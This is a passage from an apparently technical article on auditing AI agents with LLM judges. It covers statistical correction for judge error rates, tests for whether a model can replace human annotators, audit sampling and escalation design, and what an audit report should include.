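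Fiedler recommends checking whether J differs between the agents before correcting both with the same error rates, and says passing this check is necessary but not sufficient. On maths questions, the difference in J could have been chance, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the two models were practically tied. The check can miss differences between agents because J depends only on the sum of the two error rates. For example, a judge might have false positive and false negative rates of 0.2 and 0.2 on one agent, and 0.3 and 0.1 on another. J is 0.6 for both, but correcting the second agent's score with the first agent's rates would overrate it by 0.1 / 0.6, or 17 points. Comparing each error rate separately between agents is safer.

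Judges also seem to treat web agents unequally. Rosset and colleagues used their Universal Verifier to check the judges supplied with three benchmarks. Of the runs that the verifier failed, those judges passed 60%, 23% and 25% when the agent was the small model Fara-7B, and 72%, 49% and 49% when the agent was GPT-5. Part of that difference may come from the verifier, which also fails some successful runs. A stronger agent has more successes that the verifier can wrongly fail, and a benchmark's judge that correctly passes them would appear to be making mistakes.

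A judge's error rates can also differ between sets of tasks. The verifier passed 71% of GPT-5's runs on the WebVoyager benchmark. Correcting that figure with the error rates measured on the in-house runs gives (0.71 − 0.01) / 0.67, or 104%, which is impossible. Either the verifier rejects a smaller share of successes on these tasks, or the 140 in-house labels gave a poor estimate of that share. An auditor who gets a corrected rate above 100% or below 0% should collect new labels instead of rounding the rate to the nearest possible value.

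### When the human labels are wrong

All of these methods estimate the success rate that the labellers would have reported if they had judged every run. If the labellers miss the same failures as the judge, the two agree on those runs, so the correction leaves the error in place. Collecting more labels would then narrow the interval around the estimate without correcting the error.

Correcting an audit with the first verdicts of CUAVerifierBench's annotators would target a success rate of about 39%, while using the verdicts they gave after reading the model's reasoning would target about 25%. No formula can determine which set to use, so someone has to check the screenshots again.

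Random errors don't cancel out either. As with agent A earlier, a 5% failure rate is measured as 14% when 10% of verdicts are wrong at random. If two people label each run and a third settles disagreements, the measured rate falls to about 7.5%, provided all three make errors independently. The third person is needed for only 18% of runs. A majority can still miss failures that are hard to see, so one objection backed by specific evidence should be enough to trigger a review.

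### Testing whether a model can replace a person

An auditor may also want a model to stand in for one of the people who supply the labels. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test for this, which asks whether the model agrees with a panel about as well as the panel's own members do:

1. Have at least three people label the same 50 to 100 randomly chosen items, and have the model label them too.
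2. Set one person aside. For each item, compare how well that person and the model each match the remaining people.
3. Find the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count in both.
4. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε, for the cost of human labels. Calderon and colleagues use an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
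5. Repeat for each person, with a correction for running several tests.
6. Accept the model if it wins against at least half of the people.

Suppose that on 100 items the model matches the other annotators better than an expert does on 12, worse on 18 and equally well on 70. The model then does at least as well as the expert on 82% of items, and the expert does at least as well as the model on 88%. The model passes the test with an ε of 0.2, but not with the 0.1 used for crowd workers. ε is higher for experts because they cost more, so the test makes the most expensive people the easiest to replace, even though an audit may need them most.

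On nine of the ten datasets that Calderon and colleagues tried, at least one model passed the test with some prompt. But the basic test works poorly for an audit in which failures are rare. If three people agree that 95 of 100 runs succeeded and 5 failed, a judge that marks every run a success ties with each of them on 95 runs and loses on 5. With an ε of 0.1, it still beats all three. The paper includes a modification for such imbalanced labels, and an auditor should use it.

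A newer test avoids this problem and doesn't need the same people to label every item. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, compare panels with and without the model:

1. Collect at least three human labels for each of about 100 items.
2. Draw a random set of items, allowing repeats, and three human labels for each.
3. Make a copy in which the model's label replaces one of the three.
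4. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for both sets.
5. Allow alpha to fall by 0.1 × (1 − human alpha). If people reach 0.60, for example, the mixed panel may drop to 0.56.
6. Repeat a few hundred times, and accept the model if the mixed panel stays within the allowance in at least 95% of the repetitions.

In the example with five failures, human alpha is 1, which leaves no allowance. The judge that passes everything lowers alpha to about 0.48, so it fails.

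Across 18 models and 20 datasets, 71 of 201 combinations passed with a step-by-step prompt, and 95 passed when each model was judged on its best prompt. Results varied widely by task, from every model passing on the sentiment of restaurant reviews to none passing on persuasion. On one image dataset with known correct answers, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of those passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

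Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human alpha is below 0.2, because a model that answers at random can start to pass once alpha falls below 0.1. In the film-recommendation ratings that Müller and colleagues collected, alpha was 0.28 for accuracy, which would be high enough to use the test, and 0.14 for how human the recommender seemed, which would be too low.

A model that passes either test can still produce a biased pass rate. It can match a panel as well as a typical panel member does and yet make most of its mistakes in one direction, so the audit has to correct the pass rate.

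### Designing the audit

#### Whom to ask and how to sample

An audit needs both users, who know what they meant, and third-party judges, who can check what happened. The auditor can draw a random sample of requests, show the evidence to the users who made them and ask for their verdicts, and have third-party judges check the facts for the same requests. If enough users reply, their answers can serve as the trusted labels in prediction-powered inference. But this method assumes that the labelled runs are a random sample, so if mostly delighted and angry users reply, the corrected estimate will treat their views as typical of all users.

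The sample has to include runs from every agent in the comparison. If possible, the agents should get the same requests, so that a hard request counts against all of them. Fiedler keeps these paired runs together when calculating intervals. When the success rate is near 30%, about 320 labels per agent give a margin of error of 5 points without a judge's help, so that is a sensible starting size until the auditor knows how good her judge is.

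#### How many people per item

The number of labels each item needs depends on what the audit reports. Suppose a company can pay for 600 ratings of recommendation conversations, and a single rating has a reliability of 0.30, as Müller and colleagues found for accuracy. If the company rates 120 conversations five times each, the margin of error on the average score is nearly 50% wider than if it rates 600 conversations once each. For an average score, it is therefore better to rate more conversations with fewer ratings each, provided that many different people give the ratings and their differences in strictness even out.

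Listing which conversations failed requires several ratings of each conversation, and so does testing the judge. Müller and colleagues warn that a model matched to single human ratings is probably learning noise. With yes-or-no verdicts, random errors bias even the total count, so a reasonable minimum is two people rating each conversation, with a tie-breaker when they disagree.

#### When to abstain or escalate

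The remaining human effort should go to runs that the judge is likely to get wrong. In *LLM-Assisted Relevance Assessments*, Takehi, Voorhees and colleagues (2025) have a model estimate the probability of each relevance grade and send people the documents whose top two grades are closest in probability. They use people's labels to recalibrate the model's probabilities before choosing the next document. When the budget runs out, the recalibrated model labels the rest. On four TREC collections, this method reproduced the ranking of search systems from full human labelling better than the alternatives at almost every budget.

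Recalibration matters because a model's confidence can be a poor indicator of whether its verdict is right, as it was for the small search judges. An auditor should also escalate runs where two different judges disagree or where the judge can't cite evidence. If people disagree because they read the request differently, the auditor should ask the user what she meant. If she can't be reached, the audit can report the result under each reading.

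An auditor can't use only the escalated runs as the calibration sample, because the judge's error rate on them may differ from its overall rate. Suppose a judge escalates the fifth of runs that it finds hard, and is wrong on 30% of those and 5% of the others. Its overall error rate is 10%, but an estimate from the escalated runs alone would be 30%. The auditor needs either a separate random sample or a sample in which each run has a known probability of selection and is weighted by the inverse of that probability. If she labels one hard run in 10 and one ordinary run in 100, each labeled hard run counts as 10 runs and each labeled ordinary run as 100.

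An audit can include the runs its judge abstains on by having people label a random sample of them. Suppose a judge decides 8,000 of 10,000 runs, and the corrected success rate for those is 55%. If people label a random 100 of the other 2,000 and pass 40, the estimated overall success rate is 0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 40%, or 52%. Leaving the abstentions out would give 55%, and counting them as failures would give 44%.

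#### What to report

Wang and colleagues found that the choice of judge could move a phone agent by as many as 13 places in a ranking, so a success rate without details of its judge is hard to interpret. Fiedler's checklist for such reports asks for the correction method, the judge's error rates and J with intervals, the size of the calibration sample, and whether the agents shared it. An intent audit should add:

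- the judge's model and prompt, and what it could see
- the raw pass rate beside the corrected one
- who supplied the human labels, how often they agreed, and how many users replied
- the rule for scoring underspecified requests
- the share of runs that the judge left undecided or that went to a person.

For the agent in the earlier example, the main result would be that the Universal Verifier passed 21% of 10,000 runs and that the estimated success rate, after correction with 140 randomly chosen human labels, is 30% (95% interval 25% to 35%). If J is low or the error rates differ between agents, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than trying other corrections until one gives a better answer.
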